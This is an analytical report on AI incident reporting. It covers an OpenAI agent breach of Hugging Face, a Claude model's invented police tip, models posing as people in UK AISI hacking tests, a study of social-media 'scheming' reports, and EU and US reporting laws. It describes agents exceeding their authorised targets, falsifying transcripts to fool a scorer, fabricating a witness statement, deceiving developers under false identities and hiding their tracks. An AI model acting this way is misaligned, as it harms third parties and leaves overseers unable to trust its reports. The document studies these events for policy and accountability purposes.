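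The sponsors probably started before the attack became public, since they could hardly have worked all this out in two days. Lieu has also pointed to June's export controls in arguing for the bill, because the government had no procedure for an AI emergency and had to improvise with a trade law. That argument doesn't depend on the attack. As with the FCC's robocall ruling, the incident helped advance a measure that people already had other reasons to support.

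Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face responded to the attack by asking for more regulation. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted defenders to have unrestricted open models, because commercial models had refused to analyse the attack. If OpenAI had staged the incident to obtain favourable rules, it would probably have asked for them.

Klonick's subtler criticism is that OpenAI described its own failure of control in a way that doubled as an advertisement, shortly before it was expected to sell shares to the public. She says explicitly that she is not accusing OpenAI of orchestrating the attack. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products and so helps to sell them. She argues that legislators who believe the machine is unstoppable will favor a kill switch, when the actual problem was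 a company that had disabled safeguards and contained its models badly. She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits and security standards for testing, and liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that a poor rule is hard to replace, as with the cookie notices on websites.

Her argument about the remedy is good, but she is a little unfair to the bill, which includes the incident reporting she wants. There is also some evidence that OpenAI needed a better off-switch. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, note that the company began shutting down its research models on 23 July and found a last version still running on 29 July. But a switch would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI did not know the attack was under way, and staff who had noticed earlier trouble let the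 tests continue.

The bill has not become law. In August, Lieu cited further hacks by AI agents to press for passage within the year (CNBC, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In late November, Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, still hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress met (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). OpenAI's first account has not yet led to a federal statute, and members of Congress have had the fuller August reports for months. Other federal bills on frontier AI have followed.

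### Was the July attack invented or exaggerated?

Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to the police and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. If the two companies had planned a hoax, Hugging Face would have had to file a false police report. Outside investigators later read the agents' transcripts with AI assistance and found a larger operation than OpenAI had first described. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models independently breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish.

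The admission also hurt OpenAI. By November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the company faced inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Jake Williams of the security firm IANS Research asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. Some investors may still have been impressed, but faking an attack to impress them would have been reckless, because it would have added fraud to the company's legal problems.

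The best-known claim of a planned operation, The Daily Wire's "This was an op" in September 2026, was about the publicity around Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. The article treats the Hugging Face attack as real. Its evidence for an operation is that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about five months, and that groups with funding from an Anthropic investor shared his post within minutes. This might show that campaigners coordinated their publicity, which is common, but it doesn't show that Anthropic sent him. Coxon denied coordinating with anyone. He also accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would be an odd message for a company to arrange before selling its shares.

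The charge of exaggeration has a little more merit. Williams rightly objected to OpenAI's description of its test system as "highly isolated", because agents had been getting onto the internet from it since May. The word "rogue" also makes the agents sound cleverer than they were, since they attacked Hugging Face partly because they had misunderstood how their test was scored. But OpenAI said from the start, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that it had reduced the models' refusals for the test. Its first account also understated the scale of the problem by leaving out weeks of earlier trouble.

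### How "rogue AI" language can protect a company

The claim that OpenAI framed the attack to spare its managers has the most evidence. The July announcement described what the models had done but left out the warnings staff had seen in May and June. One critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* said OpenAI was in effect saying "it's not us to blame, it's the model". In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, called the story of machines gone rogue a distraction from the real problem.

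Nguyen and colleagues worry about how this language will affect the official inquiries. They count 64 days between OpenAI's first warning and the end of the shutdown, and argue that investigators should examine the decisions managers made in that time. They write that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved risk "building the company's defense for it". The company could then present the attack as new and unforeseeable, and questions about the model's mind would replace ordinary questions about negligence.

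The main evidence for this criticism came from OpenAI. On 18 September, *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) presented the idea as a revelation on the conservative site Townhall, though neither its headline nor its summary identifies the report in question. Klonick had argued much the same in July, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion three weeks before Bolt, using the technical report that OpenAI published in August. OpenAI's first account may have protected its managers, but the August report was the earliest full account of the missed warnings, and anyone who blames the managers relies heavily on it.

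Townhall goes too far in calling the incident "human error, not a rogue AI attack". Managers missed warnings and restarted the tests, but the agents also knowingly went beyond the targets they were allowed to attack. Both explanations can be true, because a company can be negligent about a model that behaves badly, just as it can about any other hazard it creates.

Nguyen and colleagues make a similar mistake when they say a model's outputs are "simply the result" of human processes and decisions. This may be a sound starting point for deciding who is liable, but the model's behaviour can be evidence about those decisions. When Anthropic studied why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, it traced part of the likely cause to its own choice of which version to release. Investigators who looked only at the faulty test environment would have missed that choice.

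## False reports in public channels: the Philadelphia police tip and unverified screenshots

Incident reports come from the public as well as from AI companies. Anyone can send a tip to the police or post a screenshot of a chatbot behaving badly, and the people who receive it usually know nothing about the sender. These channels have to be open because witnesses who must first prove their identity may never come forward, but some reports will be false. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about an unsolved killing. Researchers have begun to collect reports about AI from equally open channels as evidence for policymakers.

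### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in the tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case". The message included a made-up sighting of someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page.

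The website marked the tip as spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and it never reached a homicide investigator. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, seventy-two days after the tip, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. They found the message in the site's records only after Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) made the story public on 9 October, while Anthropic was still preparing to publish its own report that day.

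Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, give out personal data, buy anything or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The company attributes most of the incidents in its October report to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because no instruction that Anthropic has described clearly forbade it. The model was more likely looking for something to do on a page whose obvious use is to send a tip. The act was unintended on the scale used for the matplotlib dispute.

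Neither the police nor Anthropic has suggested that anyone meant to mislead the investigation or influence policy, and nobody stood to gain. Even so, the White House announced a new requirement on the day the story came out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of misconduct, some of it on federal, state and local government websites. A State Department official said that one of the company's models had submitted twenty visa applications through a public form, none of which the department processed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that White House officials then said AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". The officials named no penalty for failing to disclose.

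The tip probably had little to do with this. The officials' statement concerned the misuse of "government and other systems" generally and did not mention Philadelphia. It also responded to Anthropic's own disclosure, which nobody has shown to be false, so there is no sign of capture. But the officials called the conduct "fraudulent", which normally implies an intent to deceive that nobody has established.

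### Whether anyone else could have traced it

The model left the form's name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police do not appear to have said whether their site recorded the sender's IP address. An address might have led them to Anthropic or to a cloud provider if someone had traced it, but few people investigate spam.

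Even a successful trace would have identified only the computers that sent the message. A prank by an employee and an unsupervised model in a test would have left much the same trail. The police would have needed the model's instructions and the transcript of its actions to tell them apart. Anthropic held both, so in practice nobody else could have established the full cause. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun was in a similar position and released only part of the record. Anthropic came forward but did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request. The public knows that this one was in Philadelphia because the police said so.

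If the tip had reached a detective, the best defence against it would have been its content, which anyone who had read the page could have written. Such a statement barely changes the odds that the sender saw anything, because a stranger could produce it about as easily as a real witness. Police often hold back details of a crime for this reason. The same check works on reports about AI systems, since an unpublished detail that the developer can look up, such as an error code, is harder to invent than a vivid description.

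### Models that posed as people

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported more elaborate deception during its hacking tests, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic used fake identities with real people, according to ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026). In one case Claude Mythos 5 researched the developers of a public software project and used false identities to seek their approval for malicious code. After people noticed, the model tried to hide what it had done and continued under a new name.

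The institute counted 19 related cases and identified no real-world harm. It accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. It had removed the models' usual safeguards and deliberately connected them to the internet, which Anthropic says is no longer its standard practice. ABC News explained most of this in its article, but the headline mentioned only a cyberattack, so anyone who read only the headline would not have known that it happened in a test.

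These models were trying to complete an assigned exercise, not to plant a story. But people who run open channels tend to trust a claim more when a second stranger supports it, and one agent can now pose as both strangers. Blocking an account does not necessarily stop whoever was behind it.

### Collecting incidents from social media

The largest attempt to gather public reports of AI misbehaviour is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. The researchers looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. They wanted cases from ordinary use because most evidence of scheming had come from laboratory experiments, which critics say can push a model into misbehaving.

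The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI and either misconduct or a reaction such as shock. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. One language model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored the evidence in each out of nine. The researchers kept posts that scored at least five and merged those describing the same event.

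| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored five or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (nearly three-quarters) scored exactly five. Under the researchers' scoring guide, a five means that misconduct is a more likely explanation than anything mundane, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. Quoting only the total of 698 leaves out these reservations.

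Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that reports may be false. They name four ways a report may mislead and try to guard against each, mainly through their instructions to the scoring model.

| Why a report may mislead | Safeguard | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forged the transcript | Filter out promotions, scams, memes and jokes, and judge whether the evidence is plausible | A plausible forgery in a sober post |
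| The user lied or exaggerated | Give a low score if the context is unclear or the user's own prompting may explain the behaviour | Context that the user invented or left out |
| The model made an ordinary mistake | When in doubt, treat it as a mistake | A mistake that looks purposeful in a short extract |
| The behaviour came from an experiment | Exclude tests and research findings | A test that the user did not mention |

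All these safeguards rely on how a post looks, so they should remove most jokes and careless fakes but cannot show where a screenshot came from. Shared conversation links are better evidence because the chatbot company hosts the text and the user cannot edit it. The researchers say that such links "cannot be doctored or faked". That is fair as a description of the text, but a user can still coax a model into saying something alarming and share only the last conversation of many. Screenshots are also the only option for documenting many AI agents, which often work outside a chat window.

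The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts scored each one, and the researchers compared the results using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their combined judgement, so the model reads posts about as well as an expert does. But the experts and the model saw the same screenshots, so a good forgery could have fooled them all and raised the score.

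The number of forgeries that got through is unknown, but even a low rate would matter because the researchers started with so many posts. If, for example, one in a thousand of the posts that passed the first screening contained a forgery good enough to score five, forgeries would account for about 183 of the 895 posts that scored five, or a fifth.

The study's most quoted result will probably be the rise in incidents. The researchers found 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts passing the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. If forgeries had stayed a constant share of those posts, they would also have risen only 1.7-fold, so forgery could explain the rest of the increase only if it became more common or more convincing. However, the last month began on 9 February, soon after Moltbook opened and around the time of the matplotlib dispute. More people were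 running agents, and more people wanted to see screenshots of them, including invented ones like some from Moltbook. The count cannot separate a rise in misconduct from a rise in the use of agents or in the rewards for posting about misconduct.

The attack on Scott Shambaugh had the highest score, eight out of nine. The researchers write that the agent acted outside "the intentions of the deployer", but this rests mainly on the account of the deployer, the anonymous person who ran the agent. Even this case, the best documented in the collection, is uncertain, so a single screenshot from a stranger deserves more caution.

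### Databases that rely on the press

Shaffer Shane and colleagues turned to social media partly because they thought the existing catalogues missed too much. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to add it. The OECD's monitor relies more on software to find and classify news stories. According to the study, such catalogues draw heavily or exclusively on the press, so they favour novel or emotional stories and may take weeks or months to add an event.

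An editor or a program can check that a story exists, involves AI and meets the catalogue's definition of an incident, but these checks do not establish that the event happened as described. A typical entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), carries a summary that the monitor labels as AI-generated and a warning not to present the information as the OECD's official view. According to the entry, the monitor included the event because misconfigured test environments led Claude to break into real systems.

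That was Anthropic's explanation in July. The entry is dated 1 September, the day after Anthropic began to revise that explanation and eight days before it published its full assessment. The OECD's summary is not exactly false, since the configuration mistake did let the models out, but anyone using it to count causes would attribute the case to a faulty test environment. The AI Incident Database handled the matplotlib case better by putting "Allegedly" in the title.

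Press coverage provides some checking. In the Philadelphia case, reporters had statements from both the police and Anthropic, which had no reason to protect each other. But several articles about one event may all rely on a single post or press release, and a catalogue that links to each of them makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Several newspapers printed the Tennessee students' invented press release, and such a catalogue would have listed each one as a source.

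Relying on the press also leaves gaps. No database or social media search could have found the Philadelphia tip until October, almost three months after the incident, because nobody outside Anthropic knew that an AI model had written it. By contrast, anyone with an image editor could have made up an incident and circulated it in an afternoon.

### Signals and findings

Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend their data by pointing to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator, the MHRA. The regulator cannot be sure that any one report is right. A patient who faints after taking a pill may have fainted because of the illness or for an unrelated reason. The reports are still valuable because a pattern among them can be a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. Concluding that the medicine causes fainting requires further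 evidence.

If 5% of the reports about one medicine mention fainting, compared with 1% of the reports about other medicines, assessors have a reason to investigate a possible link. The difference does not prove that the medicine causes fainting, because the people who take it may be older or more seriously ill. Assessors can check medical records and clinical trials to find out.

The comparison supports using screenshots to form hypotheses or to notice a sudden rise in complaints. In July 2025 a user's posts on X about Replit's AI coding agent drew wide attention and, according to the study, forced a change to the product. A reporting system that required proof first would have been slower.

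But false reports about AI are likely to be less random than false reports about medicines. Most patients who blame the wrong pill do so independently, so their mistakes tend to spread across many products. People who fake screenshots copy whatever has recently attracted attention, and one person can run several accounts. Their fakes would therefore cluster around one model or one kind of misconduct, as reports of a real problem would. Reports about AI are also harder to follow up. A doctor can usually examine the patient who reported a reaction, but the user and the developer hold the full record of a chatbot conversation, and either may refuse to share it.

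The researchers suggest further checks for some uses, such as contacting the person who posted the report. They also propose using "representative individual credible incidents to inform policymaking". Such a check should be compulsory for that use, because a rule based on one case loses its justification if the case is false, while a trend can still hold if a few reports are forged. A legislator who sees an alarming screenshot has good reason to ask the developer for the stored conversation before drafting anything, though the developer may be free to decline unless one of the new reporting laws applies.

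## What incident reporting laws require anyone to verify

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws. Under the European and American laws, the developer writes the first official account of what went wrong. Regulators can sometimes check that account, but the laws seldom require them to.

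### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, border control or medical devices, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

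Article 73 has less effect for now than its starting date suggests. The copy of the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 73*) gives that date as 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The final text of the amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps Article 73's date but postpones the rules that define a high-risk system. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

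The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Article 73 therefore seems to be in force but to apply to almost nothing. A hiring system sold this year could stay exempt permanently if its maker never changes the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The guidance is late too. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft after the omnibus.

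| Law | Who must report | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | In force on paper, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
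| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The voluntary code is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A provider can sign it or meet the same obligations in another way. The omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because a company that follows one is not legally presumed to have complied with the Act.

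### Who decides that an incident has happened

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition depends on cause, so a company has to form a view of what caused the harm before it knows whether it must report. Article 73 requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, or a suspicion if someone has died. But the company makes that judgement about its own product, and if it decides that a user was to blame, it may send no report, which leaves the regulator with nothing to check.

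California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
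- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Only the deception clause applies before anyone is harmed. New York's final law adopts the same definition. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The deception clause excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour". Without this exclusion, reports from safety tests would far outnumber reports of spontaneous cases. But before filing a report, the developer has to decide whether the behaviour was provoked.

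The attack on Hugging Face shows how difficult this can be. It injured nobody, so in California probably only the deception clause could apply. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their transcripts to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. Even then, OpenAI would have had to make the first judgment about whether these crude forgeries showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

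European law is no clearer. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. One difficulty is that much of the Act concerns products on the market, while most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model inside a company's own test.

### What regulators may check, and what they must

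After reporting an incident under Article 73, a company must carry out its own investigation, assess the risk, correct the problem and cooperate with the authorities. The national authority has seven days from the report to take "appropriate measures" under the EU's general rules on unsafe products. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. These rules sensibly aim to contain a danger quickly, but nothing in the article requires anyone to test the company's explanation. An unverified account could reach the Commission within days and look more official because it came through a national regulator.

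The AI Office has stronger powers over some products. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as with many chatbots, the omnibus lets officials enter business premises, copy records and question staff. They can also demand access to the system, bring in independent experts and order the company to keep data. The outside investigators who went to OpenAI had none of these powers. The AI Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, without waiting for an incident report.

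Officials can enter only premises in the EU, so this power is of little use if the relevant staff work in San Francisco. The inspection powers also cover AI systems rather than the models underlying them. For models, the EU AI Office's first tool is a request for documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Providers that ignore a request, or give incomplete or misleading answers, face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

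The omnibus likewise applies its specific fine for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" only to replies to a request, which excludes a company's original incident report. The AI Office could still treat a false report as a breach of the duty to report, which carries a separate fine. It would be safer to ask the company the same questions again in a formal request, because an omission like Cruise's would then clearly be punishable.

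SB 53 requires less. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect their records. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This is the right policy because Anthropic's mistaken explanation of July 2026 was better than no explanation, and fining companies for honest errors would encourage them to say as little as possible.

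In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that the attorney general could sue developers for failing to submit required reports or for making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

California also exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined data. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and probably encourages candour. But if a developer reports the wrong cause, the error could enter the state's totals, and no outsider would be able to recognise the case and object.

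### Keeping the evidence

Article 73 has one rule that directly protects evidence. While investigating, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider does not need their permission, and the rule covers only alterations made during an investigation. OpenAI's replacement of its shared service and its shutdown of the research model both made events harder to study, and a company could describe either step as containment.

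The AI Office can order a company to keep its data, but by then the company may already have deleted some. A general duty to keep logs would help more. The AI Act has one for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed it. SB 53 does not require companies to keep the transcripts of an incident. Company policies are not a reliable substitute. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of eleven AI companies and found that only about half had a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents.

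### Reports from other people

A second account of an incident is one of the best checks on a company's own. California's motor vehicle regulator learned from another agency what Cruise had left out of its account. SB 53 lets any member of the public report an incident, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review those reports. In the EU, anyone can use an online tool to allege that a provider supervised by the AI Office has breached the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model.

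These channels are likely to catch things that developers miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. But someone could also submit a complaint with a faked screenshot. In Europe, a convincing fake might lead to a request for records or even an inspection, which would waste officials' time but probably expose the forgery. In California, the same fake might stay on file with nobody required to examine it.

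### Short deadlines and staged filing

Fifteen days is often enough to establish that something went wrong but not why, as the Tesla crash in Texas showed. Splitting the report into an early notice of what happened and a later account of the cause makes more sense than extending the deadline, because regulators may need to act while the danger continues.

Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later, but sets no date for the complete report. Under the code of practice, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within sixty days of resolving it. SB 53 only permits a developer to amend its report.

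Anthropic's test incidents show how the code's timetable might work. Suppose the five-day limit had applied from 24 July, when Anthropic had found the first three cases. The first report, due on 29 July, would have attributed the incidents to a faulty test environment. An update on 26 August would probably have repeated this, because Anthropic did not publish its preliminary revision until 31 August. The next update, due on 23 September, could have included the full assessment and corrected the cause, so the official account would have been wrong for up to eight weeks.

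Filing in stages works only if readers treat the first report as provisional, which depends partly on what the form covers. Sidhu and colleagues compared several forms and found little agreement among them. On the Commission's template, filers first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the root cause for the final report. Under the OECD's framework, they provide much more at the outset, such as whether the AI system was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether anyone had misused it or relied on it too heavily. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how much a first report should include about causes, but warn that vague questions may produce useless answers unless a formal investigation follows.

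Asking for an explanation early can help, because investigators can compare a dated explanation with later versions. But people can easily mistake a "human error" box ticked on the second day for a finding.

The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose separates observations from guesses quite well. Each incident gets a number that links its first, follow-up and final reports, and each report is automatically timestamped on submission. Reporters mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did in one field, with the instruction "Avoid causal explanations", and put suspected causes in another, where "Unknown" is an acceptable answer. If Anthropic had used such a form in July, Claude's break-ins would have gone in the field for what the system did, and its supposed belief that it was in a simulation would have gone under suspected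 causes.

The template has no place to record who checked an entry marked "known" or where the supporting logs are. Its list of suspected causes also doesn't include the possibility that someone staged the event. A regulator could add all three without making the form much longer.

### When a report should go further

A regulator that receives many reports must also decide which to pass on to other governments. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a flowchart of eight criteria for this decision. Each case ends in one of three ways: governments coordinate a response, they share information or offer help, or they do nothing.

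Under the flowchart, officials first judge whether AI was a cause, giving a level of confidence instead of a plain yes or no. If AI played no part, the case goes no further. They then check for exclusions, such as military uses. A case escalates at once, even without confirmed harm, if a model has helped someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if its weights have leaked, or if its developer has lost control of it. For the rest, officials look for related incidents and assess how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible and whether the incident was a near miss.

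This approach rightly puts cause first, and it comes closer than any other proposal or law discussed here to requiring attribution before action. But a confidence level is only as reliable as the evidence it is based on.

Gomez and colleagues defend early escalation by analogy with international health rules, which require notification of a single smallpox case. They would use it only where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The argument is strong, since waiting for deaths would defeat the purpose. The analogy is weaker on proof, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox from a sample but no comparable test shows that a developer has lost control of a model. A claim that triggers action before any harm occurs is also easier to fake, because nobody expects to find victims or damage.

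The criteria have another weakness against deception. The researchers tested them on ten cases to find out what they would miss, but none of the ten is a known hoax, so the test reveals little about false alarms. One criterion groups incidents that share a root cause so that many small harms can together count as severe, which is useful for harms such as mass-produced deepfakes. But unless officials check the cause of each report before grouping them, fifty copies of one forged screenshot could also count as a pattern.

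### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office is the only one of these regulators with much of a public record so far. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people and could impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the Office planned to rely mainly on informal "compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers where the dialogues fell short.

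The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to general-purpose model providers on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes a clear change from the cooperative approach of earlier months. His firm represents such providers, so he saw both approaches first-hand. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

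In October a Commission vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked these requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic's test incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says that the Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. No published finding or fine appears to have followed by early December.

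A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office already knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented this as a failure to follow EU rules, but acknowledged that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may or may not have broken the law. Companies will keep deciding for themselves which incidents are serious enough to report until the Commission or a court settles the threshold.

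### The federal bills

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents. The White House's demand for disclosure in October was not a statute, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require reports, has not passed.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three broader proposals were before Congress in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's reporting duties could continue alongside them.

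The SAFE AI Act would help most with verifying incidents because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If the evaluators had access to the transcripts, they could read them before the company settled on an explanation, and they might notice early warnings like those OpenAI left out of its first announcement. But they could also grow too close to the companies they work in. Most of the draft's measures would not start for eighteen months.

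## What the cases share and which safeguards would have helped

Reporting laws mostly leave developers to explain their own incidents. Most of the false accounts described so far were discredited when someone found evidence that their authors did not control. By then, officials had often begun to respond.

| Case | Who stood to gain | What settled the cause | How long it took | Policy by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
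| Mukden, 1931 | The plotters and Japan's expansionists | Confessions, hidden guns, troop movements | 17 years | Occupation, a puppet state and a war |
| Flight 800, 1996 | Officials who avoided seeming callous | A crash investigation | Still open after nearly three years | Anti-terrorism measures, signed and funded |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | Russia, if the US charges are right | A mismatch inside the malware, then an indictment | 4 weeks for the forgery, 32 months for charges | No known action against North Korea |
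| Texas Tesla crash, 2021 | Tesla's critics, briefly | A home camera and the car's recorder | Footage the next month, full account after 22 months | Crash-reporting order on day 73 |
| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise | The full video and a tip from another agency | Up to 22 days for the state regulator | Cruise kept its permit until then |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Kramer, perhaps also the candidate he worked for | Phone companies' records and a confession | 1 day for the fake, 5 weeks for the confession | FCC ruling on day 18 |
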